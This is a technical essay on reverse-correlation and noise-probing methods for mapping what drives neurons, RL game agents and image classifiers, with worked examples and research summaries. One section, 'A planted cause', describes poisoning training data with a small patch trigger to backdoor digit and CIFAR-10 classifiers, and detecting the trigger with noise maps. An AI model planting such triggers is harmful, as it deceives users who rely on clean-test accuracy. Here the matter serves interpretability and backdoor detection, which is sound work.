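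The average that Agüera y Arcas and Fairhall measured in their model neuron also mixed the trigger with the history, because each spike cuts the filter short. The mixture depends on how far apart the spikes are. Stronger noise brings the cell to its threshold sooner, which changes the shape of the average and makes the neuron seem to adapt even though its filter and threshold are fixed.

Restricting the analysis to isolated spikes removed the mixing but introduced a bias. A long silence before a spike means the input contained nothing strong enough to trigger one, so the average input during the silence is below zero. The silence also reduced the variance along a series of directions. These directions neither cause nor prevent spikes, though they can be mistaken for suppressive features. Agüera y Arcas and Fairhall separated them from the real feature by looking 45 to 65 milliseconds before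 the spike, where the true filter has almost vanished but the silence patterns remain. Two directions were nearly absent from that window. One was the neuron's exponential filter, and the other arose because the voltage must be rising when it crosses the threshold. The main effects were clear after about 10,000 spikes.

The same reasoning works for the agent. Among steps that follow a left action, the previous frame averages 0.70 whether the agent now goes left or right. Selecting only those steps produces this value in both averages, so it cancels when the experimenter subtracts one from the other. The difference is zero, which is correct because the previous frame has no direct effect.

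With a network, the experimenter can go further and set the history directly. They copy the memory at one moment, fix the previous action and try thousands of different next frames, so every frame in the resulting map is tested with the same history. The map holds for that memory and previous action, so the experimenter has to repeat the procedure for others.

### When the agent decides before it acts

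An agent may also gather evidence over several frames and stop when it has enough. Suppose it watches five frames, each of which favours left (+1) or right (−1) at random, and adds them up with equal weight. If it always waits for all five frames and follows the total, the average value of every frame before a left choice is 0.375. If it commits as soon as the total reaches +2 or −2, the averages change:

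| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 | Frame 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No early commitment | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Early commitment, all trials | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Early commitment, only trials still undecided when the frame appears | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

On half the trials, the first two frames agree and settle the choice. Later frames on those trials cannot affect the choice, so including them lowers the later averages. The kernel therefore makes the agent appear to weight early frames more heavily, even though the weights are equal.

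Okazawa, Sha and colleagues (2018), in *Psychophysical reverse correlation reflects both sensory and decision-making processes*, analyzed this distortion in people. They proved that a fixed decision bound does no harm in itself. For an observer who adds up evidence continuously and responds at the moment of reaching the bound,

K(t) = 2σ²w(t) / B

where K is the average stimulus for one choice minus the average for the other, σ² is the variance of the stimulus, w is the weight at time t and B is the height of the bound. The kernel is then proportional to the weights. The last row of the table agrees with this formula. With σ² = 1, w = 1 and B = 2, K is 1, which is the difference between +0.5 for left and −0.5 for right. The final frame has twice the value because the agent must choose at the deadline, when a total of 1 is enough. Okazawa and colleagues found the same inflation in simulations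 where the bound falls over time.

Lining up the trials by the moment of commitment instead makes the weights seem to rise just before the choice, although they are still equal. The last frame before a left choice is always +1 because it completed the decision, and the frame before it averages 0.75.

People also take a variable time to report a decision, and frames that arrive during the delay have no effect. Okazawa and colleagues asked 13 people to judge which way a cloud of dots was moving and to answer when ready. The kernels fell during the trial. A model with constant weights, a bound and a variable delay predicted much of that shape (R² = 0.57), although it was fitted only to the choices and response times. The same approach worked somewhat better for nine people who judged faces whose eyes, nose and mouth varied independently (R² = 0.74). Allowing the weights to change over time did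 not significantly improve the fits.

The shape of a kernel cannot identify the decision process by itself. In further simulations with constant weights, Okazawa and colleagues obtained falling, rising and flat kernels by changing the delay and the rate at which the bound fell, in a model that also included leaky memory and competition between the options. A falling kernel still correctly describes influence, because later frames affect fewer choices, but it is not reliable evidence of how the agent weights those frames.

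Okazawa and colleagues recommend measuring decision times and fitting an explicit model of the decision. With a network, the experimenter can find when the agent commits by copying its memory at each step of a trial, replacing all the remaining frames with frames from other trials, and running the copy to the end. If the agent makes the same choice whatever the replacements contain, it had already committed. Averaging each frame only over trials that were still undecided when it appeared then removes the decline.

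### When the action changes the next observation

While a game runs, the agent partly determines its own input. Suppose a lamp on the screen lights up whenever the last move was left. The agent tends to move in streaks, so the lamp is lit before 80% of left moves but only 20% of other moves. An average of the frames recorded before left moves therefore shows the lamp prominently, even if the network ignores it.

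Injected noise does not have this problem, because it is independent of the agent's past actions. In closed-loop probing, it is the only part of the observation that the experimenter can treat as a cause of later actions.

Its effect may still pass through the game, and the kernel then includes the agent's corrections. Suppose the agent can move its paddle by any distance, and at each step it covers half the gap it sees between the paddle and a stationary ball. Noise that makes the gap look 1 unit larger adds 0.5 to the move. The paddle is then 0.5 too far over, so the next move is 0.25 smaller than it would have been, the one after is 0.125 smaller, and so on. The closed-loop kernel is

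0.5, −0.25, −0.125, −0.0625, …

This policy has no memory, and its own kernel is 0.5 followed by zeros. The negative entries come from the paddle's position, which keeps the error until the agent corrects it.

To separate the two, the experimenter can record the observations from a game, add noise and replay them to the policy, ignoring its actions. The kernel from the replay is 0.5 followed by zeros, and the difference between the two kernels is the game's contribution. However, the replayed frames continue as if the agent had never reacted to the noise. A recurrent policy may respond differently when the paddle's movement does not match the policy's recent actions. Comparing the actions during the replay with those in the original game shows how often this mismatch arises.

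### Recurrent policies that settle into loops

Li and colleagues studied the agent and its environment as one system, whose state includes both the game's state and the contents of the agent's memory. They trained three kinds of recurrent network on mazes and on simple video games with randomly generated levels. In one task, the agent could see only the 3-by-3 block of squares around it in a 10-by-10 maze. It attempted the same maze repeatedly, returning to the start each time but keeping its memory.

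Once an agent had found its way, its memory repeatedly traced the same closed loop. When Li and colleagues disturbed the agent's position or its memory, the system left the loop briefly and then returned. A loop that attracts nearby paths in this way is called a limit cycle. To measure the attraction, they ran pairs of simulations that differed by a tiny disturbance and averaged the logarithm of the factor by which their separation grew at each step. The result was typically negative for trained policies, meaning that the disturbance shrank, and positive for networks with random weights, where it grew.

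This mostly favors kernel methods, because a system in which small disturbances die out has a finite memory for them. At the measured average of −0.05 per step, a disturbance shrinks to 5% of its size in 60 steps, so a kernel of 60 frames would capture most of its effect. However, this average describes the agent and game together, and the policy's own memory may fade at a different rate. Li and colleagues also found that the network's dynamics were contracting near the loop.

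Effects can also cancel over a loop. If a bright patch on the left pushes the agent left on the way out of a corridor and right on the way back, its average effect over the whole loop is zero. The experimenter should therefore calculate a separate kernel for each stage of the loop, just as a moving ball requires separate maps or alignment.

Returning repeatedly to the start helps produce these loops because it gives the memory a nearly periodic stream of observations. To test whether this fully explained the loops, Li and colleagues replayed observation sequences to networks that began with random memories. They kept only the loops in which the network chose the actions that had originally produced those observations. They found such self-consistent loops in trained networks but not in random ones. The same check would help with kernels from replayed games, because it excludes states that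 the agent could not sustain in play.

Different loops corresponded to different behaviour, and similar routes through a maze had similar loops. Li and colleagues then edited the memory directly, setting the few directions most closely related to behaviour to their values for the best route and randomizing the rest. The agents typically settled on that route after about 50 steps instead of about 250. Randomizing only those few directions removed the advantage. These experiments support a causal role for the loops, at least in tasks that start over repeatedly. Li and colleagues expect that agents in continuous tasks may settle into other patterns, such as fixed points or chaos.

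If an agent's memory can settle into several loops, a kernel measured with weak noise describes how inputs adjust the agent's behaviour within one of them. It can miss an input that would make the agent switch routes, because small disturbances fade before they move the memory into another loop. Finding such an input requires making larger changes to what the agent sees, such as replacing several consecutive frames with frames from a different maze, and then checking which loop the memory settles into.

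## When the noise is unlike anything the policy was trained on

Suppose the game agent follows the ball whenever it sees exactly one small bright spot, and otherwise moves towards the brighter half of the screen. During play there is always one ball, so the agent hardly ever uses the fallback rule. Pure noise contains many bright spots, so the agent uses only the fallback rule. The action-triggered average for "left" then shows a bright left half and no ball. The two half-maps agree, the pattern is much stronger than in the shuffled maps, and the map predicts the agent's responses to new noise. The map is correct for noise, but we learn almost nothing from it about how the agent plays.

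Noise added to a real frame can cause the same problem if it is strong enough. In 2017, Robert Geirhos and colleagues found that image-recognition networks under strong noise gave only one or two answers, whatever the picture showed. Newer networks may be less affected. If noise makes a policy favor one direction regardless of the frame, the flip rates from the strength test will show this.

The average logit difference gives an earlier warning. If the response is roughly linear around a frame, the noise cancels out and the average difference between the left and right logits stays about the same. If the left logit is 1.95 higher on the clean frame but only 0.3 higher on average under noise, the noise itself has changed the response, and the map describes that changed response.

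### Neurons under noise and under natural scenes

Physiologists have mapped the same cells using both noise and naturalistic stimuli. In *Spatial Adaptation of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cells Between Artificial and Natural Stimuli*, Vystrčilová, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) used recordings of 172 ganglion cells from two marmoset retinas, which were shown white noise and then a naturalistic movie with simulated eye movements. They fitted a separate linear-nonlinear model to each cell for each stimulus. The filters had a centre and a surrounding ring of opposite sign. In all four groups of cells, the ring was stronger under the movie, and in one group, the OFF midget cells, the centre was also larger.

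They then took the spatial filter fitted to one stimulus, refitted the model's timing and curve on the other stimulus, and predicted responses to held-out stretches of that second stimulus. These predictions were always worse than those made with a spatial filter fitted to the second stimulus. Depending on the cell group, the correlation between prediction and response fell by 0.08 to 0.20 when movie filters were used for noise, and by 0.02 to 0.08 when noise filters were used for the movie.

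Hearing shows similar differences. *Differences between Spectro-Temporal Receptive Fields Derived from Artificial and Natural Stimuli* (Laudanski, Edeline and Huetz, 2012) compared filters estimated from artificial sounds with filters estimated from animal calls that had matching spectral content and average power. For many cells in the auditory cortex, the two filters differed more than a linear model could explain.

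One possible cause is adaptation, in which a cell changes its sensitivity to suit recent input. *Retinal encoding of natural scenes* (Karamanlis, Schreyer and Gollisch, 2022) reviews evidence that the retina adjusts to average brightness and contrast. Some of this adjustment happens within the few hundred milliseconds that the eye rests on one point. A cell may therefore be in a different state when the animal looks at a flickering checkerboard than when it looks at a field.

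Vystrčilová and colleagues conclude that the marmoset cells adapt. However, a cell that never changes can also produce different filters if its response is nonlinear. The braking policy described earlier, for example, has fixed weights but gives opposite maps around bright and dark objects. Karamanlis and colleagues describe retinal cells that reverse their preference for brightening or darkening in much this way, depending on the background image.

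To separate adaptation from a fixed nonlinearity, an experimenter needs to test the cell with the same probe after each kind of stimulus. Vystrčilová and colleagues say they had no such data. They also consider whether the movie constrains the filters less tightly than noise does. They doubt that this explains everything, because ganglion cells are known to have a surround and the noise filters barely show one.

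This is easier to settle for a policy. The four-frame game agent cannot adapt to a run of noise, so any difference between its maps comes from the fixed function its network computes. The effect of that function may still resemble contrast adaptation. If a layer divides its input by the standard deviation of the current frame, adding noise of strength 0.2 to a frame with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises the standard deviation to 0.22 and reduces the effect of every pixel by more than half. A recurrent policy can adapt through its memory. To test for this, the experimenter can run one copy through noise and another through ordinary play, then compare their responses to the same test frames.

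### The dispute over natural stimuli

In December 2005, *Nature Neuroscience* printed two opposing articles on what to show a visual neuron. Felsen and Dan (2005), in *A natural approach to studying vision*, argued that natural stimuli are vital because the goal is to understand how neural circuits process what an animal encounters. Their own experiments supported this. *Cortical sensitivity to visual features in natural scenes* (Felsen, Touryan and colleagues, 2005) compared how sensitive cortical cells were to particular visual features in natural images and in random stimuli. Complex cells were markedly more sensitive to the features in natural images, but simple cells were not. The difference was due to the regular phase structure of natural images, meaning the way their component waves line up, and not to how much power the images have at coarse and fine scales.

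Rust and Movshon (2005), in *In praise of artifice*, replied that experimenters should use natural images to test models, not to build them. They noted that physiologists had used artificial stimuli to discover all the main additions to the standard model of cells in the primary visual cortex, such as extra filters, adjustments for contrast and suppression from the surroundings. Natural images contain correlations that nobody fully understands, so a feature may precede spikes only because it accompanies another feature that drives the cell. Rust and Movshon attributed poor predictions from models built with natural images to the models' lack of mechanisms that were already known.

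They also claimed that nobody had shown a response of these cells to natural images that the updated model could not explain. This is weak evidence, because they concede that nobody could yet fit the full model to a single cell, so nobody could have refuted the model this way.

Later work on the retina supports parts of both positions. Karamanlis and colleagues report that ON parasol cells respond nonlinearly to striped patterns that reverse their contrast but add up light linearly in natural images, while OFF parasol cells are nonlinear in both cases. An experimenter who used only stripes would have been wrong about how ON cells handle natural images. Karamanlis and Gollisch (2021), in *Nonlinear Spatial Integration Underlies the Diversity of Retinal Ganglion Cell Responses*, mapped several hundred mouse cells with white noise and then briefly showed them photographs. The resulting models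 predicted some cells' responses much better than others'. In support of artificial stimuli, *In Praise of Artifice Reloaded* warns that large collections of natural images can misrepresent basic visual phenomena, and uses artificial stimuli to correct a model.

Rust and Movshon make an exception for brain areas whose circuitry is unknown, where natural stimuli may be the only way to begin. A deep policy is closer to that case than to the primary visual cortex, because nobody starts with a good model of what the policy computes. But their concern about correlated features still applies fully to a policy. Controlled changes to real frames address both issues, because the real scene keeps the network near its normal state and the experimenter knows exactly what changed.

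### Why recorded frames are not enough

Averaging the real frames that preceded each action, instead of using noise, can mislead because natural inputs are correlated. Karamanlis and colleagues note that even a single retinal cell's activity under natural scenes correlates with light far outside the region that affects the cell.

Suppose a policy acts when the brightness of one patch, x₁, exceeds 1, and ignores a second patch, x₂. In recorded play both are Gaussian with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Before the action, x₁ averages 1.525 and x₂ averages 0.8 times as much, or 1.22. The raw average therefore gives the ignored patch 80% of the weight of the patch the policy uses.

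Whitening multiplies the average by the inverse of the input covariance matrix. For these two patches the calculation reduces to

weight of x₁ ∝ 1.525 − 0.8 × 1.22 = 0.549

weight of x₂ ∝ 1.22 − 0.8 × 1.525 = 0

The repair is exact here because the inputs are Gaussian. For Gaussian inputs, the average equals the covariance matrix times the mean gradient, so multiplying the average by the inverse covariance matrix gives the mean gradient, which lies along x₁.

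Now change the recordings but not the policy. The second patch stays near 0 while x₁ is between −1 and 1, jumps to about 1.65 when x₁ is higher and to about −1.65 when it is lower, and has a little random variation of its own. Its variance is still 1 and its correlation with x₁ is still 0.8. Before the action it now averages 1.65, so whitening gives

weight of x₁ ∝ 1.525 − 0.8 × 1.65 = 0.20

weight of x₂ ∝ 1.65 − 0.8 × 1.525 = 0.43

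The whitened map gives the patch the policy ignores more than twice the weight of the one it uses, because x₂ jumps at the same point as the policy's action and a straight-line fit to the actions therefore puts weight on x₂. Whitening would work on both sets of recordings if the response were a linear function of x₁, but it fails when the response is nonlinear and the inputs are non-Gaussian.

The whitened average can be very different from the true filter. Sharpee and colleagues simulated a cell with one filter and a threshold, and showed it patches of photographs. They calculated the average from exact firing rates to rule out error from limited data, but the cosine between the whitened average and the true filter was only 0.14. When they used Gaussian noise with the same covariance as the photographs, whitening recovered the filter.

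Brightness values that are not symmetrical about their mean cause a further bias. Lesica, Ishii and colleagues (2008) point out in *Estimating Receptive Fields from Responses to Natural Stimuli with Asymmetric Intensity Distributions* that natural intensities have this asymmetry, and that correcting for correlations does not remove the bias. Game frames are an extreme case, since most pixels are black most of the time and occasionally very bright.

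Whitening also magnifies sampling error. If two neighbouring pixels correlate at 0.99, they rarely differ, and the error in the estimated difference between their weights is ten times what it would be for independent pixels. Removing that extra error takes a hundred times as many frames. If a pixel never changes in the recordings, the covariance matrix has no inverse, and we cannot tell from the recordings whether the policy uses that pixel.

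### Maximally informative dimensions

Sharpee and colleagues designed a method for inputs like these. It looks for the direction in the input that provides the most information about whether the system responded, and it makes no assumption about how the inputs are distributed or what shape the response curve has. For a policy, the procedure is:

1. Choose a trial direction v and calculate v · x for every recorded frame.
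2. Make one histogram of these values for all frames and another for the frames that preceded the action.
3. Score how much the two histograms differ.
4. Adjust v to raise the score, and repeat until it stops rising.

The score is the information per action, in bits:

I(v) = Σ P(v · x | action) log₂ [P(v · x | action) / P(v · x)]

where the sum runs over the bins of the histogram.

In the two-patch example, the policy acts on 15.9% of frames, and x₁ determines which ones. The score along x₁ is therefore log₂(1/0.159), or 2.66 bits. With the Gaussian recordings, x₂ scores only 1.23 bits, and the misleading mixture from the raw average scores 2.05 bits. With the other recordings, x₂ scores 2.56 bits, so x₁ still scores higher, but a small sample could easily hide the difference.

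This method reached a cosine of 0.92 in the simulation where whitening reached 0.14. In another simulation, Sharpee and colleagues played recordings of English and Russian speech to a model auditory neuron. The ordinary averages differed between the languages, while the most informative directions matched each other and the true filter almost perfectly. They suggest that if the most informative direction does change between two sets of inputs, adaptation could be the reason. That inference assumes the search included every direction the system uses. When inputs are correlated and the system uses two directions, a search for only one can find a direction that matches neither.

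The method needs a lot of data. Reaching 0.92 took about 50,000 spikes, which at roughly one spike per 20 frames meant about a million frames of 900 pixels each. The expected error grows in proportion to the number of inputs and shrinks in proportion to the number of spikes, so the game agent, with 28,224 pixels, would need about 1.6 million examples of the action for the same accuracy.

The search is also harder than computing an average. The score can have several peaks, so Sharpee and colleagues used simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse direction to escape a minor peak. Each additional direction also multiplies the number of histogram bins. With ten bins per direction, five directions need 100,000 bins, and most will be empty without a great deal of data.

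High scores can also be misleading. For a simulated complex cell with two filters, the best single direction captured about 60% of the available information, but a random direction often captured as much because natural scenes are so strongly correlated. Two directions together captured 90%, matching the true filters within the error of the estimate.

No analysis of recordings can separate features that always vary together in them. For example, if the ball and its shadow always move together, the direction for the ball and the direction for the shadow get the same score.

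### Noise near real frames, natural noise and generated images

The simplest remedy is to add weak noise to real observations, as the game agent's specification does. The noise is independent of everything in the frame, so the map needs no whitening even though the frames contain many correlations. The method assumes that the network responds to a slightly noisy frame much as it does to a clean one, which can be tested with the average lead. It also assumes that the effects of small changes indicate the effects of the large ones that happen in play. When the ball moves by its own width, for example, some pixels go from black to white, a change ten times the size of typical noise at strength 0.1.

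Giving the noise natural structure makes large changes to a frame less unlike the training data. The experimenter can measure the covariance of recorded frames and draw Gaussian noise with the same covariance. Whitening is then valid, although it still magnifies errors where pixels are strongly correlated. Experiments on classifiers show that structured noise can also reduce the number of probes. But Gaussian noise with a natural covariance looks like clouds and contains sharp edges or balls only by chance. It lacks the phase structure that raised the sensitivity of complex cells in the experiments by Felsen and colleagues, so it may leave a ball detector as inactive as white noise does.

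A generative model can supply the structure that the noise lacks. It is a network trained on many images that turns a short list of random numbers, called a latent code, into a new image of the same kind. If the codes are Gaussian white noise, an experimenter can correlate them with the policy's logits to get the average effect of each number in the code, by the same identity that applies to pixels. *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* reports that generated animal calls evoked neural responses comparable to those for real calls, and that receptive fields estimated from the generated calls predicted responses as well as those estimated from real ones.

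The choice of generator limits what the experiment can find. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, recorded from the visual cortex of monkeys while an algorithm adjusted latent codes to make a chosen site fire faster. They ran two generators side by side. DeePSim makes texture-like images, and BigGAN makes realistic pictures of objects. These are the numbers of sessions in which the firing rate rose significantly:

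| Cortical area | Texture generator | Object generator |
|---|---|---|
| V1, the primary visual cortex | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4, an intermediate area | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior inferotemporal cortex, a later area | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

An experimenter who used only the object generator might have concluded that nothing drives V1 sites particularly well. Even when the search succeeds, the pictures can mislead. At one inferotemporal site, the object generator produced a bird-like creature on grass and the texture generator produced a brown curved surface, and the two evoked similar firing rates. Both pictures contained a curved edge, which formed the bird's neck in the first. An experimenter who saw only the first picture might have concluded that the site detects birds.

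The apparent response curve also depends on the region that the images cover. Wang and Ponce varied the final images from the object generator along many directions and examined the response curves for those that significantly changed the firing rate. After searches that had raised the rate strongly, 52% of these curves were bell-shaped and 12% rose or fell steadily. After weaker searches, 25% were bell-shaped and 36% rose or fell steadily. A steady slope may therefore be one side of a peak that the images did not reach.

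*Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) uses generated images to test verbal explanations of what drives a neuron. The team trained a network, called a "digital twin", to predict the responses of real neurons in V1 and V4. For each neuron, they used the twin to find the 15 most activating and 15 least activating pictures in a collection of 1.2 million. A language model summarized what each set had in common, and an image generator made new pictures from the summary. The twin predicted that the new pictures would drive 96.1% of V4 neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images, compared with about 10% for random pictures. Descriptions of what suppresses a neuron worked for 97.6% of V4 neurons but only 56% of V1 neurons, perhaps because the fine visual detail that matters in V1 is hard to put into words.

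The twin was used both to select the original pictures and to evaluate the new ones, so an error in the twin could go unnoticed. A policy needs no twin, since the experimenter can show the new pictures to the policy itself. But a successful picture shows only that the description is sufficient to produce an effective image. A generator prompted for "a ball on the left" may also draw a shadow, and changing one latent number may move both the ball and the shadow. Generated frames therefore do not by themselves separate features that the generator has learned to combine. Using them also assumes that the generator covers the situations the agent meets.

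### Predicting real decisions

Every remedy needs a test on frames that the experimenter did not use to make the map. The procedure that Vystrčilová and colleagues used on the retina suits a policy well:

1. Record many games and set some aside whole. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so splitting a single game between fitting and testing would make the predictions look better than they are.
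2. Take the filter from the noise experiment and freeze it. Fit only the response curve, using the games that were not set aside.
3. Predict the logit difference on the reserved games.
4. Compare the result with that of a filter fitted directly to recorded play, and with a simple guess such as the average logit difference.

Refitting the curve matters because real frames may cover a different range of contrast from the noise. If the noise filter still predicts much worse after refitting than the filter fitted to recorded play, its pattern does not carry over to real frames. If both predict badly, a single fixed filter is the wrong model.

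A map made around one base observation needs a more local test. Suppose left leads by 1.95 in that frame. Five frames later, the ball and paddle have moved. The experimenter multiplies the change in each patch by its estimated gradient and adds the results, which predicts that the lead will drop by 0.6, to 1.35. The experimenter compares this prediction with the network's actual lead, then repeats the test for many frames and delays. The delay at which the predictions fail shows how far from the base observation the map still applies.

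The score should use logits or probabilities where possible, because even a perfect model cannot predict the random draw of an action.

Good predictions are weaker evidence for a map than bad predictions are against it. In natural movies, a few coarse patterns account for much of the variation, and Vystrčilová and colleagues warn that filters can therefore differ substantially while predicting almost equally well. Games have the same problem. If the agent always moves towards the ball, and the shadow is on the same side of the paddle as the ball in 98% of frames, a map that marks only the shadow will predict 98% of the decisions.

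The other 2% of frames distinguish the two explanations, because the shadow map is wrong on all of them. The experimenter should score those frames separately. If the recordings contain too few of them, a simulator can produce more by moving the shadow to the other side of the paddle and leaving the ball where it is.

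## What random probing has found in trained classifiers

Image classifiers make good test cases for random probing because people have already labelled the images. Borji and Lin presented an early test, the fullest on trained networks, at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2020. They used three small image collections with ten classes each: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing, in the same 28-by-28 grey format) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of animals and vehicles). They also tested seven ready-made networks for ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 classes.

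For each network, Borji and Lin generated a million noise images, sorted them by the class the network assigned, and averaged each group. Their main digit classifier, a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, classified 99.2% of test digits correctly. It put most of the noise images in class 8. Even so, the averages for 0 to 7 were easy to recognize as digits, although none of the noise images contained a digit. When they fed the ten averages back into the network, it assigned each to the expected class except the 8, which it classified as a 2.

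### How well the maps classify real images

Borji and Lin tested how much information the maps contained by using them as templates to classify real images. They multiplied each pixel of a test image by the matching value in a map, added up the products, and chose the class whose map gave the largest sum. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Collection | Templates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
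| MNIST | Noise maps of the convolutional network | 25.8% |
| MNIST | Noise maps of a logistic regression | 47.6% |
| MNIST | Mean training image of each digit | 63.1% |
| MNIST | True weights of the logistic regression | 83.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise maps of a convolutional network | 23.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mean training image of each class | 28.7% |

Used as templates, the convolutional network's maps classified 25.8% of the digits correctly, which is much better than chance. But they were a poor model of the network. Since the network is almost always right, the template classifier agrees with it on only about a quarter of the digits.

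A logistic regression, a much simpler classifier, has one weight per pixel for each class and picks the class with the largest weighted sum. Its noise maps did not look like digits, but they classified digits nearly twice as well as the convolutional network's readable maps. A readable map is therefore not necessarily accurate. The CIFAR-10 maps support the same conclusion, since they did not resemble their classes but scored almost as well as the readable digit maps.

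Borji and Lin suggest that the maps may be readable because convolutional networks extract features as human vision does. A simpler possibility is that a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere and pools neighbouring results, so adjacent pixels tend to affect its output in similar ways and the map looks smooth. A logistic regression can give adjacent pixels opposite weights, which makes a map look speckled even when it is correct. A simple explanation for the difference in scores is that a logistic regression is itself a template classifier. Ten templates can therefore describe it almost completely, but they cannot describe a deep network.

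Even for the logistic regression, the maps matched the true weights poorly. Sampling error explains some of the mismatch, but the rest would remain even with unlimited probes. A noise image is classified as a 3 when the weighted sum for 3 is larger than the sums for the other nine digits. With Gaussian noise, the average image for 3 therefore converges on a mix of nine differences, each the weights for 3 minus the weights for one other digit. The digits whose sums most often come a close second to the sum for 3 on noise images contribute most to this mix, and they may not be the digits that people's handwritten 3s resemble.

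Uneven class counts are another problem. In one run on Fashion-MNIST, the network put 484,047 of the million noise images in the bag class and only three in the sandal class. An average of three noise images is still mostly noise. Its large random values can also produce large sums in the template test, which would then assign images from other classes to the sandal class.

The ImageNet results were close to chance. Maps from the best network, ResNet152, classified 90 of 50,000 photographs correctly (0.18%), compared with the 50 (0.1%) expected from guessing. This excess could still be luck, because photographs of the same class resemble one another and can all match the right map by chance. It would be very unlikely only if each photograph were an independent guess. ResNet152 also assigned no noise images to 564 of the 1,000 classes, so those classes had no map. GoogLeNet put all million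 noise images in a single class, and maps from two of the seven networks scored below chance. The networks had been trained on images of 224 by 224 pixels, but the noise images were 32 by 32, so they were unfamiliar in size as well as content. Borji and Lin chose the small size to save computing time and expected better results from more probes.

They also tested the digit maps by blending a map into another image and recording how often the convolutional network chose the map's class, which would happen 10% of the time by chance.

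| Share of the map in the blend | Blended with noise | Blended with a real digit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20.7% | 10.2% |
| 70% | 42.9% | 12.3% |
| 80% | 66.6% | 21.4% |
| 90% | 74.3% | 58.7% |

The maps clearly push the network towards the right class when the rest of the image is noise. They have almost no effect on an image of a real digit until the digit has nearly faded away. We would expect some of this difference, because a real digit gives the network strong evidence for another class and noise does not. But we would also see it if a map measured on noise mainly described how the network handles noise.

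### A planted cause

The template scores cannot show whether a map has found the pixels that cause a network's decisions, because nobody knew in advance which pixels those were. In another experiment, Borji and Lin planted the cause themselves, so they knew which pixels a map should find.

In one experiment, half of the 0s in the MNIST training set had a small x-shaped patch of 3 by 3 pixels in the top left corner and were relabelled as 1s. The other 0s and all the other digits were unchanged. A convolutional network trained on this set classified clean digits almost perfectly, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. But when every 0 in the test set had the patch, the network classified them as 1s. A second network, trained on 8s that had a c-shaped patch in the top right corner and were relabelled as 9s, classified patched 8s as 9s.

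Borji and Lin then made noise maps of both networks. The maps of the network trained with the patch looked much like those of the clean network, except for a strong new spot where the patch had been. They repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10, adding an H-shaped patch to half of the bird images and labeling those images "cat", and the map showed that patch too.

This is the strongest evidence so far that random probing can find what causes a network's decisions. The experimenters knew the right answer before they made the maps, and they had confirmed that adding the patch changed the network's decision. They used the clean network as a control. A map that looks like a digit lacks this support, because a viewer can only judge whether it looks plausible.

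White noise found the patch partly because the patch was small. A random image matches the bright and dark pattern of nine given pixels one time in 512, so a million probes contain about 1,950 matches, plus many near misses that may also affect the network. For a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, an exact match would occur once in 34 million probes, so the map would depend entirely on the network's response to partial matches. Another reason is that the network had learned to respond to the patch without the rest of the 0. The patch appeared only on 0s in training, so the network could have learned to respond only to the two together, and white noise would then probably have missed the trigger.

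The digit experiments were favourable in other ways too. The corners of MNIST images are almost always black, so a spot there is easy to notice, and the patch never moved and Borji and Lin knew where to look. They tested three networks and did not measure how often a viewer unaware of the patch would find it, or would report one in a clean network. The experiment thus supports half of the definition of faithfulness. The maps marked an input that changes the output, but nobody checked whether they also marked inputs that do not change it.

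Borji and Lin compared the noise maps with the average gradient of the network's training error over real digits. The patch was visible in the average gradients but fainter, probably because the network was almost certain about most real digits. Its error on those digits was close to zero and barely changed when a few pixels did, so the gradients were tiny. The comparison does not show that correlating noise with responses is better than averaging gradients, because the two methods used different inputs and recorded different outputs. With the same Gaussian noise and the same output, they would converge on the same map.

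### Filters inside the network

Averaging also works on single units within a network. Borji and Lin fed a million random patterns to their digit and CIFAR-10 networks, recorded the responses of individual units, and calculated each unit's spike-triggered average. In the first layer, the averages were the same as the learned weights.

The theory predicts this match because a first-layer unit is exactly a linear-nonlinear model. The match confirms that the procedure works where its assumptions hold, but it is not evidence about whole networks. Borji and Lin also derived averages for deeper units, which have no single set of pixel weights for comparison, and found oriented edges like the ones that other visualization methods produce.

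Many networks use a curve called ReLU, which turns every negative sum into zero. Some units in the CIFAR-10 network gave no usable filter with ReLU, presumably because noise rarely or never made their sums positive. Borji and Lin therefore replaced ReLU in the convolutional layers with tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve that also responds to negative sums. The CIFAR-10 filters thus belong to a modified network, and the same change would not suit someone who wants to explain an existing network as it is.

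They also compared the average activity of each layer of the CIFAR-10 network for noise and for real photographs that the network assigned to a given class. The activity was very similar in the last layer, as expected, because any image that the network calls a car must produce car-like activity just before the decision. The activity was less similar in the earlier layers, which suggests that noise may reach the decision by a different route from photographs. That would help explain why noise maps predict decisions about real images so poorly.

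The route is partly the same, though. Borji and Lin took the average activity that "car" noise produced in a late convolutional layer and added it to the activity for a photograph of a frog. The network then classified the frog as a car. The method worked easily for some target classes, such as cats and birds, and less well for others, such as horses.

### Savings from structured noise

To waste fewer probes, Borji and Lin also built noise from patterns that are common in the training images. They described each MNIST training image as a sum of 960 Gabor wavelets, which are small striped patches at different sizes, angles and positions. They found 250 combinations of wavelets that accounted for 96.1% of the variation between images, and made each probe by adding up these combinations with random weights.

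A million of these probes raised the accuracy of the digit templates from 25.8% to 35.5%. On CIFAR-10, the same approach lowered accuracy from 23.7% to 21.7%, even though its maps looked more like their classes than the white-noise maps did.

Borji and Lin needed the fewest images when they generated them with autoencoders, networks that learn to compress images into a few numbers and rebuild them. They trained two autoencoders on MNIST for only two passes through the data, so that the autoencoders produced faint, imperfect digits. About 100 of these images were enough for recognizable maps, compared with about 10,000 white-noise images.

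This hundredfold saving needs careful interpretation, because as probes become more like real digits, the maps should look and score better while containing less information about the particular network. If the probes were real digits, any accurate classifier would sort them correctly, so the map for each class would be the mean image of that digit, whatever the classifier had learned to look for. Those mean images score 63.1% as templates, far higher than the convolutional network's noise maps. The method also requires a collection of suitable images, though they need no labels.

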